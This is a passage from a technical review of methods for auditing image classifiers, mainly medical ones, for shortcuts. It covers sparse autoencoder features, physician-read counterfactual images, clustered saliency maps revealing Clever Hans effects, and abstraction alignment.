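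For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and an X-ray produces the activations (3, 4). Ignoring *b*, the SAE could rebuild them from two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), using values of 3 and 4. It could also use one feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5. Both reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for two features and 5λ for one. If this combination occurs often, training will favour the single feature.

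This is how an SAE can find patterns without labels, but the SAE can also combine concepts that a doctor would separate. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents a collapsed lung and (0, 1) represents a chest drain. If the two nearly always appear together in the same proportions, a single feature for "collapsed lung with drain" incurs a smaller penalty than one feature for each. The penalty favors short descriptions of the data, regardless of medical meaning. An SAE trained on data from patients who had already been treated could therefore reproduce the confusion that an auditor wants to find.

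### Automatic names for X-ray features

Renzulli and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on MedCLIP, an image-and-text model for chest X-rays. The SAE turned 512 activations into 8,192 features and preserved 98% of the variation in the activations. About 16 features were active on a typical X-ray, and about 30% were never active.

To test whether each feature stood for one thing, the researchers measured how its activity correlated with the medical labels on the films. They summarised the spread of these correlations as an entropy, which is low when a feature correlates mainly with one label. The average was 2.25 bits for the SAE's features and 2.38 for MedCLIP's own neurons. This is a small improvement, equivalent to correlating equally with 4.8 labels instead of 5.2. Diseases that tend to occur together would keep both figures high even if every feature stood for only one thing.

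The researchers then used MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, to name the features. It looked at films that strongly activated a feature and described what they had in common. To test the description, the researchers gave MedGemma a set of films, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones matched. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

The researchers list 21 different descriptions with accuracies from 0.70 to 0.82. The most accurate was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". Only two of MedCLIP's own neurons had names that passed 0.70. The SAE had sixteen times as many features to choose from, so the counts alone exaggerate its advantage, but the distribution of accuracies also favoured it. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the names contain some information about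 what activates the features.

An accuracy of 0.73 still means 54 mistakes in 200 films, and several of the feature names suggest mixed concepts. One name combines a severe collapsed lung with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". Another combines a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs, and a third combines shadows in both lungs with a central line. These features may have merged a disease with its treatment, as in the example above, or MedGemma may have described everything visible in the strongest films. Testing the features on films that show only the disease or only the tubes would help to settle which explanation is right.

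Several features also have nearly the same name. For example, two stand for fluid around the right lung with "loculations" or "possible loculations" (separate pockets of fluid). An auditor who removed only one of them to test whether the model uses this sign might see little change because the other was still active.

Another problem is that MedGemma both proposed and tested the names. If it consistently mistook a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, it would give the feature the wrong name and then pick out the films with skin folds as matching it, so the accuracy would be high even though the name was wrong. The test measures whether MedGemma applies a description consistently, so a radiologist needs to confirm even a high-scoring name. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names, and that the names depend on which films MedGemma sees.

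Other researchers have extended the method to different radiology models. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies it to a model that handles both images and text, and *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) uses SAE features to steer such models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered up to 87.8% of performance, and a language model named the features. A radiologist could check ten features by hand, and would still need to, because a feature that detects a chest drain could contribute as much to the performance figure as one that detects disease.

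### Features named by pathologists

In prostate cancer, the names have come from pathologists' own drawings. Pathologists grade the cancer by the shapes the glands form under the microscope, assigning each area to Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5, with 5 the most aggressive. Pattern 3 has separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 includes poorly formed glands and cribriform glands, which have several holes like a sieve. Pattern 5 includes cords and solid groups of cancer cells, and comedonecrosis, where the tissue in the middle has died.

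Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies. They then trained it further on 812 small tissue samples in which three pathologists had outlined certain shapes. The features had to predict what share of the pathologists had marked each shape at each point, and a penalty limited how many features could be used to predict each shape. This gave names to 69 features. A separate network used all 2,048 features to assign the Gleason patterns.

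The researchers tested the names on samples from groups of pathologists whose drawings they had left out of this training. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random spot with the shape gets a higher value than a random spot without it. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.95 for cords and 0.90 for cribriform glands, but only 0.76 for poorly formed glands and 0.72 for comedonecrosis. The cribriform features scored 0.85 on biopsies from another hospital, but these came from only 21 patients, so the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.72 to 0.98).

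Some features are less specific than their names suggest. Of the 24 cribriform features, 20 matched cribriform glands better than any other shape, but only 3 of the 12 features for solid groups and 1 of the 5 for comedonecrosis matched their own shape best. Most of these features also belonged to the set for cords, because the shapes often occurred together in the pathologists' drawings. Expert labels do not prevent features from mixing concepts that occur together in the tissue.

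To see whether the grading network used the named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues set those features to zero and counted how many areas the network assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they did the same to 20 random sets of unnamed features, matched to the named ones in number and in how often they were active. The table gives the change in the number of areas assigned to each pattern on 100 slides.

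| Pattern | Named features removed | Change, named features | Change, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network depends on the named features, especially for patterns 3 and 5. Nearly half of the pattern 4 areas survived, and slightly more than half did on the full set of 506 slides. The network must therefore also use unnamed features to detect pattern 4. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that one kind of pattern 4 gland had too few examples to receive its own features, which could partly explain why so many of these areas survived. The unnamed features could also include a proxy, which the experiment does not rule out.

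The random sets are a fair test of whether removing any features would do similar damage, but a weaker test of whether the network depends on the particular shapes. The researchers matched the random sets on overall activity, but the named features are much more active in tumours than in other tissue. Removing unnamed features that are equally active in tumours would be a harder comparison. Removing the cribriform features eliminated 32% of the pattern 4 areas across all the slides, and the researchers could also check whether the grade changes mainly where pathologists see cribriform glands.

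An SAE can also help find features that clinicians would not want a model to use. *EXPOSE* (Zafeiriou and colleagues, 2026) identifies features associated with where and how a slide was produced, then suppresses them before predicting whether prostate cancer will return. This requires a record of each slide's origin, which hospitals usually have, rather than a pathologist's drawing.

In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026), pathologists also directly interpreted the features of Virchow2, a large pathology model, so that the researchers could audit and steer it. Zafeiriou and colleagues have not yet tested whether their maps and feature removals help pathologists grade biopsies, but they propose a study of this as the next step.

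### Checking features against gene activity

Experts can disagree about a shape, and some cell types are hard to identify by eye, so *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) uses gene activity as the reference. Its slides come with measurements of which genes are active at each place in the tissue, which indicate the cell types present. The researchers trained SAEs on 11 image models, eight of them made for pathology, and looked for the group of features that best tracked each of 52 cell types across the tissue.

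In the pathology models, the best groups had an average correlation of 0.57 with the location of the pancreas's hormone-producing cells, compared with 0.09 in models trained on ordinary photographs. For mast cells and three other types of immune cell, the pathology models averaged only 0.02–0.04. For T cells, models trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as the pathology models. The features that correlate with T cells may respond to something simple that accompanies them, such as dense clusters of small dark nuclei, in which case "T cell" would be too narrow a name for those features.

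Supervised probes correlated more strongly with the cell types than the SAE features did. Average correlations across the models were 0.33–0.54 for the probes and 0.21–0.37 for the features. A model can therefore contain more information about a cell type than its best-matching features suggest. An auditor who finds no good feature should try a probe before concluding that the model has not learned the concept.

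The benchmark also shows why a search by name needs a measure of how well the features match. On one pancreas slide, the best group of features in Virchow, a pathology model, had a correlation of 0.67 with the hormone-producing cells. In CHIEF, another pathology model, the best group was active across much of the tissue, and its correlation on that slide was −0.27. A search for the cell type in either model would return a group of features under the same name.

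## Physicians reading counterfactual images

The audits described so far start from named concepts, which come from a clinician's list of signs or from a second model. A physician can also start from pictures. Software alters an X-ray until the classifier's output changes, and the physician describes how the new version, called a counterfactual image, differs from the original. If the hospital's network relies on the tag, the software may add a tag to the corner of a healthy film when it alters the film to raise the arthritis score. The engineer could notice this without having suspected the tag.

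In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) contrasted counterfactual images with methods that highlight important areas of the input. They saw particular promise for counterfactual images in medicine, where the relevant information often consists of texture and structure. A saliency map only colours the knee joint, but a counterfactual image would let the physician see the bone spur grow or the contrast change.

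### Training a generator to change the answer

A second network, called a generator, makes these images. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (preprint, May 2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used one to audit skin-cancer classifiers. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

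To use their method on the arthritis network, the engineer would give the generator a film and a target, such as an arthritis score between 0.9 and 1. The generator returns an altered film. Its training combines three penalties, while the classifier stays fixed:

- The answer penalty is *t* ln(*t*/*p*) + (1 − *t*) ln((1 − *t*)/(1 − *p*)), where *t* is the middle of the target range and *p* is the classifier's score for the altered film. With a target of 0.95, a score of 0.60 costs 0.33 and a score of 0.90 costs only 0.02.
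- The realism penalty comes from another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real films from altered ones. The penalty is high when the discriminator recognises a film as altered.
- The similarity penalty makes the generator turn the altered film back into the original. It grows with the difference between the restored film and the real one.

Earlier researchers had suggested a weight of 100 for the similarity penalty, but DeGrave and colleagues lowered it to 3 so that people could see the changes. The size of a change in these pictures therefore depends partly on that choice, and a classifier might switch its answer after a much smaller change than the one the physician sees.

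They also corrected a flaw in the discriminator. In the earlier version, it compared images altered towards "malignant" with real images that the classifier already scored as malignant. If those real images often contained rulers, the generator could learn to draw rulers to make its images more convincing, even if the classifier ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues compared the altered images with real images of every kind, which removes this reason to draw a ruler.

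This makes irrelevant changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. If lesions and the surrounding skin usually darken together in real images, a generator may darken both to keep the picture realistic, even if the classifier responds to only one of them.

### Two dermatologists and 960 pairs

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). DeepDerm reproduced a famous academic classifier. ModelDerm was also academic, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. The fifth was a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition. According to Stanford University's HAI institute, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based models for dermatology, but anyone could download the two apps.

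The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and 889 ordinary photographs. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each set of images. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

The generator made two versions of each starting image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other. If the generator slightly blurred everything it produced, both versions would be blurry, so nobody would mistake the blur for a sign of cancer.

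The researchers kept a starting image only if each of the five classifiers gave opposite answers to its own two altered versions of that image, and neither dermatologist saw obvious flaws in any of the versions. They used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, which makes 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Using the same images for every classifier made the comparison fair, but it limited the audit to images that all the generators could alter convincingly, which may not be typical.

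Two dermatologists with six years' experience each, both co-authors of the study, examined the pairs independently. Software shuffled the pairs and hid which classifier each came from and which version was supposed to be malignant. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had examined 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of options, but the dermatologists could still type in new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so a full set of 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

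### Pigment, hair and a pink tint

The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. The table shows how this and other features affected the classifiers.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Towards melanoma |
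| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Towards melanoma |
| Blue-white veil | Towards melanoma, mainly for the competition model | Towards melanoma |
| Darker background skin, in photographs | Towards melanoma | No established use |
| Hair on the background skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in photographs | No established use |
| More visible skin grooves | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
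| Pink tint | Towards benign or melanoma, depending on the classifier | No established use |

The classifiers therefore used pigment much as dermatologists do, but also relied on features that a dermatologist would probably not have listed as concepts to test. Not all of these are clearly shortcuts. Hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and skin grooves can indicate location, age or exposure to the sun. But a classifier that treats hair as a sign of a harmless lesion could give a different answer after a patient shaves.

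ModelDerm probably responded unusually to dark lesions because its makers had trained it only on ordinary photographs. It also tended to disagree with the dermatologists about which dermoscopic image in a pair looked more like melanoma. Scanoma agreed with them most on both sets of images, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier that agrees more with dermatologists isn't necessarily better at diagnosis.

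Darker background skin is the most worrying entry in the table. It was the second most common difference in the photographs and was most prominent for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. Sometimes the generator darkened the skin just around the lesion or in a shadow, and sometimes it darkened all the skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to lighting, because the generator may change both together. They could investigate this by photographing the same people under different lights.

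### Recolouring 20,260 images

The pink tint was easier to test because ordinary software can change an image's colour without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues converted every dermoscopic image to a format that stores brightness separately from colour, shifted the colour by a fixed amount, converted the image back and ran each classifier again. They repeated this for a range of colours.

The results matched what the dermatologists had described. Making images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. A different camera setting could therefore change a patient's result, and the direction of the change could differ between apps or models.

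This is much stronger evidence than the generated pairs alone, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed and used all 20,260 images. It also supports the dermatologists' interpretation that the pinkness came from lighting or colour balance rather than inflamed skin. DeGrave and colleagues take the result as support for the other features too. It does seem to support the method in general, but each feature still needs its own test, and they had no reliable way to add or remove most of them separately. Hair would be a good feature to test, since a doctor could photograph a lesion before and after shaving the skin around it.

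The recolouring test also shows why one can't rank features by how often the dermatologists noted them. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition model, in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, but recolouring had its largest effect on DeepDerm. How often they note a feature depends on how many images it applies to, how readily the generator draws it and how easily people see it. A faint change could have a large effect on a classifier but rarely appear in the notes. The sizes of the effects are also hard to compare, because a change of 0.17 on one classifier's scale may mean something different on another's.

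### One attribute at a time

Several features can change at once in these pairs, so a much darker lesion could distract a dermatologist from a slight change in the skin. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2024) used a generator called StylEx to change one attribute at a time. In a blog post of the same title, Google Research explains that StylEx can work with an existing classifier without modifying it.

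StylEx turns an image into a list of 5,952 numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained to make the rebuilt image look like the original and get the same prediction from the classifier. This pushes it to keep details that affect the prediction, even faint ones. Ideally, each number controls one visible attribute, such as the width of a blood vessel.

In the preprint by Lang and colleagues, software chose the attributes to show people. It discarded the first 2,048 numbers, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. It then raised and lowered each remaining number by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, half from each class, and counted how often the prediction moved by more than 0.15. An attribute typically had to move the prediction that much in more than 10% of the images in both classes, or more than 20% in one class. The researchers adjusted these thresholds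 to leave about ten attributes per classifier.

A cue could escape this search if StylEx spread it over several numbers, each with only a small effect. One expert for each kind of image also filtered the results, choosing which attributes to discuss partly by whether the change looked physiologically plausible. This saves time when looking for new signs of disease, but it is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a shortcut such as a printed tag has nothing to do with physiology.

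### Enlarged hearts and eyeliner

Lang and colleagues tested classifiers on eight tasks. The classifiers predicted cataracts, poorly controlled blood sugar and low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) from photographs of the front of the eye. They predicted sex, smoking and high blood pressure from photographs of the retina, and race and whether the film was abnormal from chest X-rays. The researchers aimed for an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, where guessing gives 0.5. Four of the eight classifiers fell below 0.8, with the lowest at 0.70, so some of the counterfactual images were made to explain fairly weak classifiers.

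The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, an eye doctor and a chest radiologist. For each attribute, they watched how five images and their predictions changed. The clinicians described what they saw, and then the social scientists added their notes. Everyone reviewed all the notes independently before a group discussion.

Some attributes were signs doctors already knew. A larger left side of the heart made the X-ray classifier more likely to predict an abnormality, and spokes in the lens made the eye classifier more likely to predict a cataract. Wider retinal veins made a prediction of smoking more likely, and narrower arteries made a prediction of high blood pressure more likely. Lang and colleagues treated these findings as a check that StylEx could recover real signs.

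Other attributes pointed to confounders, which are outside factors that link a feature to a diagnosis. Thicker, denser eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin, and also more likely to predict that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a proxy for sex.

On chest X-rays, exposure affected the classifier's prediction of an abnormality. The abstract refers to underexposure, but the results describe over-exposed, darker films. The panel suggested that the cause was portable X-ray machines. Portable X-rays vary more in exposure, and staff often take them at the bedside of sicker patients. If the panel is right, the classifier has learned something about how the hospital cares for its patients, much as the arthritis network has learned about the tag.

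The panel also found possible new signs. Paler eyelid edges raised the prediction of poorly controlled blood sugar, perhaps because diabetes is associated with disease of the oil glands in the eyelids. More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina raised the prediction that the person was male, the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. Doctors do not learn to tell a person's sex from the retina, so a task like this has no intended concept to compare with.

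### Plausible explanations for opposite results

Experts can easily explain a result that did not occur. One attribute they considered was the thickness of the corneal arcus, a pale ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew whether a thicker ring raised or lowered the model's prediction of high blood sugar, they reasoned that it should raise it, because older people are likely to have worse blood sugar control, but it lowered the prediction.

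People who knew the data then suggested another explanation. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained may have been healthier than usual. The researchers checked this by plotting blood sugar and eye disease against age, and the plots supported it. The first explanation made just as much medical sense, so if the ring had raised the prediction, the panel might have accepted that explanation without looking at the data.

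A higher collarbone on the X-ray made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite, because bedside films tend to show the collarbone higher and Black patients in the United States have higher rates of hospitalisation. But in this collection, bedside-style films made up 68.9% of the films of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients. This difference fits the direction of the effect, though seven percentage points may not explain all of it. The panel also considered curvature of the spine and left the question open.

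The pictures directly show only that a particular change to an image changes the prediction. The panel may name the change incorrectly or be wrong about why the feature accompanies the diagnosis. Lang and colleagues therefore present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses and say that their method can't establish causes.

Researchers could test whether the haemoglobin classifier uses eyeliner by photographing the same people with and without it on the same day. Their haemoglobin would hardly change, so a consistent change in the prediction would have to come from the makeup. To find out whether eyeliner is only a proxy for sex, they could check whether it is still associated with low haemoglobin among women of the same age.

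For the chest X-rays, Lang and colleagues suggest training separate models for bedside and standard films. If the bedside explanation is right, exposure should matter much less in each model. The pale-eyelid finding needs a clinical study that examines the oil glands and tests whether pallor predicts blood sugar in new patients. Until then, doctors have no good reason to use pallor as a sign.

### Diffusion models and realistic lesions

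DeGrave and Lang both used generators trained against a discriminator. Newer work often uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, used one to add or remove signs of diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. The method has three steps:

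1. Software adds noise to a real photograph of the retina, but stops halfway so that some of its structure remains.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise a little at a time. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the chosen diagnosis.
3. A penalty for moving too far from the original acts throughout, to preserve the patient's blood vessels and other structures.

The diffusion model doesn't depend on the classifier, so an auditor could train it once and use it with several classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues had to train a new generator for each classifier.

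Six eye doctors and four AI researchers tried to pick out the generated photograph from sets of three. They succeeded 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The eye doctors succeeded 90.4% of the time with images from an older method. Five eye doctors then graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and correctly graded 81% of the real ones and 78% of the generated ones. This suggests that the generated lesions looked like the disease, but the generated images in this test were chosen because most people in the first test had taken them for real. With another kind of retinal scan, experts identified the generated images more often than chance.

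For an audit, the source of the lesions matters more. When an ordinary classifier guided the diffusion model, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. An ordinary classifier can change its answer because of differences that people can't see, so the researchers brought in a robust classifier trained to resist such tiny changes. It produced clear lesions, but its balanced accuracy, which gives healthy and diseased eyes equal weight, was 74.4%, compared with 80.7% for the ordinary classifier.

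The final method uses the robust classifier's gradient but keeps it close in direction to the ordinary classifier's. This suits the main purpose of teaching students and patients. An auditor of the ordinary classifier should be more careful, because a clear haemorrhage in the image may come more from the robust classifier than from the ordinary one.

The penalty for moving away from the original image also affects what a doctor sees. A strong penalty left traces of lesions in eyes that were supposed to look healthy, while a weak one removed the lesions but also changed some blood vessels. A doctor who saw only the images made with the weak penalty might conclude that the classifier uses the shape of the vessels.

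### Separating stain from tissue

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to measure one of these side effects. Its system, MoPaDi, turns a piece of a tissue slide into 512 numbers, shifts the numbers towards another diagnosis and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from the result. The classifiers it was used to explain use the same 512 numbers, so an engineer would need to adapt the method to audit a network she had already trained.

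One classifier predicted microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers. Three pathologists used a checklist to compare original and altered images. As the predicted instability increased, they saw more solid growth, more mucus and glands that were less organised, all of which fit earlier research. But a checklist loses part of the advantage of counterfactual images, because it directs people to features that somebody has already named. Many altered images also changed colour, which suggested that the classifier might be using differences in how hospitals stain their slides.

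The researchers tested this with two hybrid images for each pair. One had the original tissue with the altered image's stain, and the other had the altered tissue with the original stain. If *f* is the classifier's score for instability before its conversion to a probability, the contribution of the stain is

½ [*f*(new stain) − *f*(original)] + ½ [*f*(fully altered) − *f*(new tissue)]

The tissue's contribution is calculated the same way. Suppose the original image scores 0, the image with only the new stain scores 1, the image with only the new tissue scores 7, and the fully altered image scores 9. The new stain raises the score by 1 with the original tissue and by 2 with the new tissue, so it contributes the average, 1.5. The tissue contributes the remaining 7.5.

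In the real test, altering images towards instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. The tissue contributed a median of 7.4 and the stain 1.1. The classifier therefore seems to rely mainly on tissue structure, with some influence from the stain. These figures are approximate because the software that swaps stains may not separate stain from tissue perfectly. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.73, and Žigutytė and colleagues treat it mainly as a case study in auditing.

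They also ran the altered images through three independent classifiers, and the outputs of all three shifted in the intended direction. This makes it less likely that the changes were a quirk of one network. But they had trained all three on the same collection of slides as the original classifier, so all four could rely on the same shortcut.

### Cues missing from the pictures

Another result from MoPaDi is harder to interpret. When the researchers altered images of one type of lung cancer to look like another, some kept features of the first type even after the classifier's prediction had changed. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely more on other features. The generator could also have failed to remove the remaining features, and the images would look the same in either case.

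A cue's absence from the images is ambiguous in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues changed their generator's design because the earlier one lost fine details such as hair. With the earlier design, the dermatologists might never have learned that hair mattered to the classifiers. The engineer could miss the tag for a similar reason. A generator trained on films from a clinic without tags would have no examples to learn from, and even one trained on tagged films might turn the small letters into a grey smudge.

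Retraining a generator can help expose results that were accidents of one training run. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained generators from scratch, the same features varied between the benign and malignant versions of the images. But generators with the same design may all fail to draw the same details, so an engineer would learn more by comparing different designs.

People can miss cues too. Lang and colleagues found some attributes that experts could see changing but could not clearly describe or explain. Two dermatologists with similar training may overlook the same things, even when the classifiers' answers are hidden from them. A photographer might have noticed a change in colour balance sooner, and an engineer might recognise the marks that a particular scanner leaves.

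Recolouring confirmed a cue that the dermatologists had noticed, but it could not reveal any they had missed. To estimate how often a counterfactual audit misses a shortcut, researchers could use classifiers with planted signals, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps. They would train a generator for each classifier, show the image pairs to physicians who did not know about the signals, and count how many signals the physicians described. Planting different kinds of signal, such as a tag, a blur and a slight change in brightness, would also show which kinds the generators fail to draw and which the physicians overlook.

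## Checks outside medicine

Researchers working on photographs and text have used software to reduce the evidence to an amount that a person can look through, partly because their collections are so large. Two dermatologists can compare 960 pairs of skin images in a few days each, but nobody can study every saliency map for many thousands of photographs. Another reason is that no textbook lists the signs that identify an everyday object such as a horse.

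### Four ways to recognise a horse

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two accurate classifiers of everyday photographs, a deep neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. In some horse pictures, the network's saliency map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where a copyright tag named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection of 9,963 images had such a tag.

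The researchers confirmed the fault by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They named the fault after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

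Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's whole score among the pixels instead of measuring how fast the score changes. LRP starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a share of 6 and received contributions of 3 and 1, the two neurons that fed it get 4.5 and 1.5.

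To avoid reading the maps one by one, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them:

1. Software calculates a map for every image of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. It links similar maps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is called spectral clustering.
4. It estimates the number of groups from a list of numbers called eigenvalues, which has one value near zero for each well-separated group. If the list begins 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40, the jump after the fourth value suggests four groups.

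The horse pictures formed four groups. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two they marked the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. A person could look at a few examples from each group, recognise the tag and reject it. The hurdles are harder to judge, because they are a reasonable clue to a horse but would not help to identify a horse in a field.

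Clustering also revealed a fault that the researchers had missed when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes by hand. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the maps marked the borders. The network accepted only square images, so software had padded the pictures at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

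The method groups maps by where they are bright, which is probably why one kind of tag produced two groups. A shortcut that occupies the same pixels as the object, such as the colour of a horse's coat, might not form its own group.

A person also has to decide whether a strategy is a fault. The same paper describes a network that learned to play a pinball video game. Its saliency maps gradually stopped marking the flippers, and the researchers found that it scored by nudging the table to keep the ball rolling over a switch. The game allowed this, but a real pinball machine would soon have ended the turn. Whether the strategy is a fault depends on whether the network's makers wanted it to play the video game or real pinball.

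### Models trained without labels

Many newer image models learn without class labels, for example by matching pictures to captions or by recognising two crops of the same picture. Other people then train small classifiers on these models' activations, so a shortcut in one model can spread to many products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for such shortcuts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

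The researchers explained similarity because these models have no "horse" score to explain. A model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the dot product of two lists is the model's similarity score for the two images. An extension of LRP traces this similarity score back to both images and gives a score to every pair of patches, one from each image. If two pictures of garbage trucks count as similar because of a logo in the corner of each, the pair of logos gets a high score.

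This happened with the image-and-text model CLIP. For fish, the explanations for CLIP and two models trained on crops, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, marked people instead of the fish. The researchers then tested classifiers built on these models, first on ordinary pictures and then on pictures where the cue no longer helped. To create the second set, they added a logo to every picture for the truck test, and kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes for the fish test.

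| Model | Task | Ordinary pictures | Cue no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 8 kinds of truck | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP, repaired | 8 kinds of truck | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Trained with labels | 8 kinds of truck | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CLIP | 16 kinds of fish | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 16 kinds of fish | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 16 kinds of fish | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 16 kinds of fish | 86.2% | 84.2% |

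The model trained with labels also lost two points on the fish pictures with people, so some of the fall may be because these pictures are harder. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is hard to explain by the difficulty of the pictures alone. The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and the logo then made almost no difference.

Kauffmann and colleagues blame these faults more on the training task than on coincidences in the data. Text and faces often help a model match a picture to its caption, and a person in the middle of a picture helps it match two crops of that picture. If they are right, collecting more pictures of the same kind would not help much.

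One of their cases was a COVID-19 classifier they built on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. It reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. All the films with COVID-19 came from one collection, while the films without it came from that collection and another. The classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 on 40% of the films without it from the shared collection. The test set had only 25 such films, so this figure is imprecise. In the examples shown, the model matched films with COVID-19 by the text printed on them.

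Kauffmann and colleagues also found a cue that people would struggle to see. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which scores a picture by how far its pixels differ from those in pictures of defect-free products. The saliency maps mostly marked the real defects, but part of the score came from the background. When the researchers split the score by how fine the detail was, the background's share came mostly from very fine detail.

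This mattered when they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. The new method smoothed away fine detail, and the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring every picture first recovered most of the lost performance, with an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.80 without the blur. An ordinary map had shown that the background mattered, but a second kind of explanation was needed to show why.

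The researchers chose the examples and decided which cues were irrelevant. They did not test whether other people would reach the same conclusions from the same pictures.

### Right concepts, wrong relations

A classifier could pass a separate check for each of its concepts and still relate them wrongly. Suppose it has accurate signals for elephants, mushrooms and mice, but has learned to group things by colour. Concept activation vectors for the three might show no problem. The fault would appear when the classifier has low confidence about a grey mushroom and ranks "elephant" as the second most likely label.

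*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024; presented at CHI 2025) checks whether a model's concepts match the intended ones by examining which answers the model confuses. The method starts with a hierarchy that people have already agreed on, in which, for example, maples and oaks are trees. It places the model's probability for each answer at the bottom of the hierarchy, then adds the probabilities up level by level. If the model shares the human grouping, most of its uncertainty should disappear one level up.

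One measure of a classifier's uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each answer. Suppose a classifier gives its top three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on each of three pictures. The entropy is 1.37 bits each time, so the classifier seems equally unsure about all three pictures.

- On the first picture, the answers are maple, oak and willow. One level up, "tree" has a probability of 1, and the uncertainty falls to 0.
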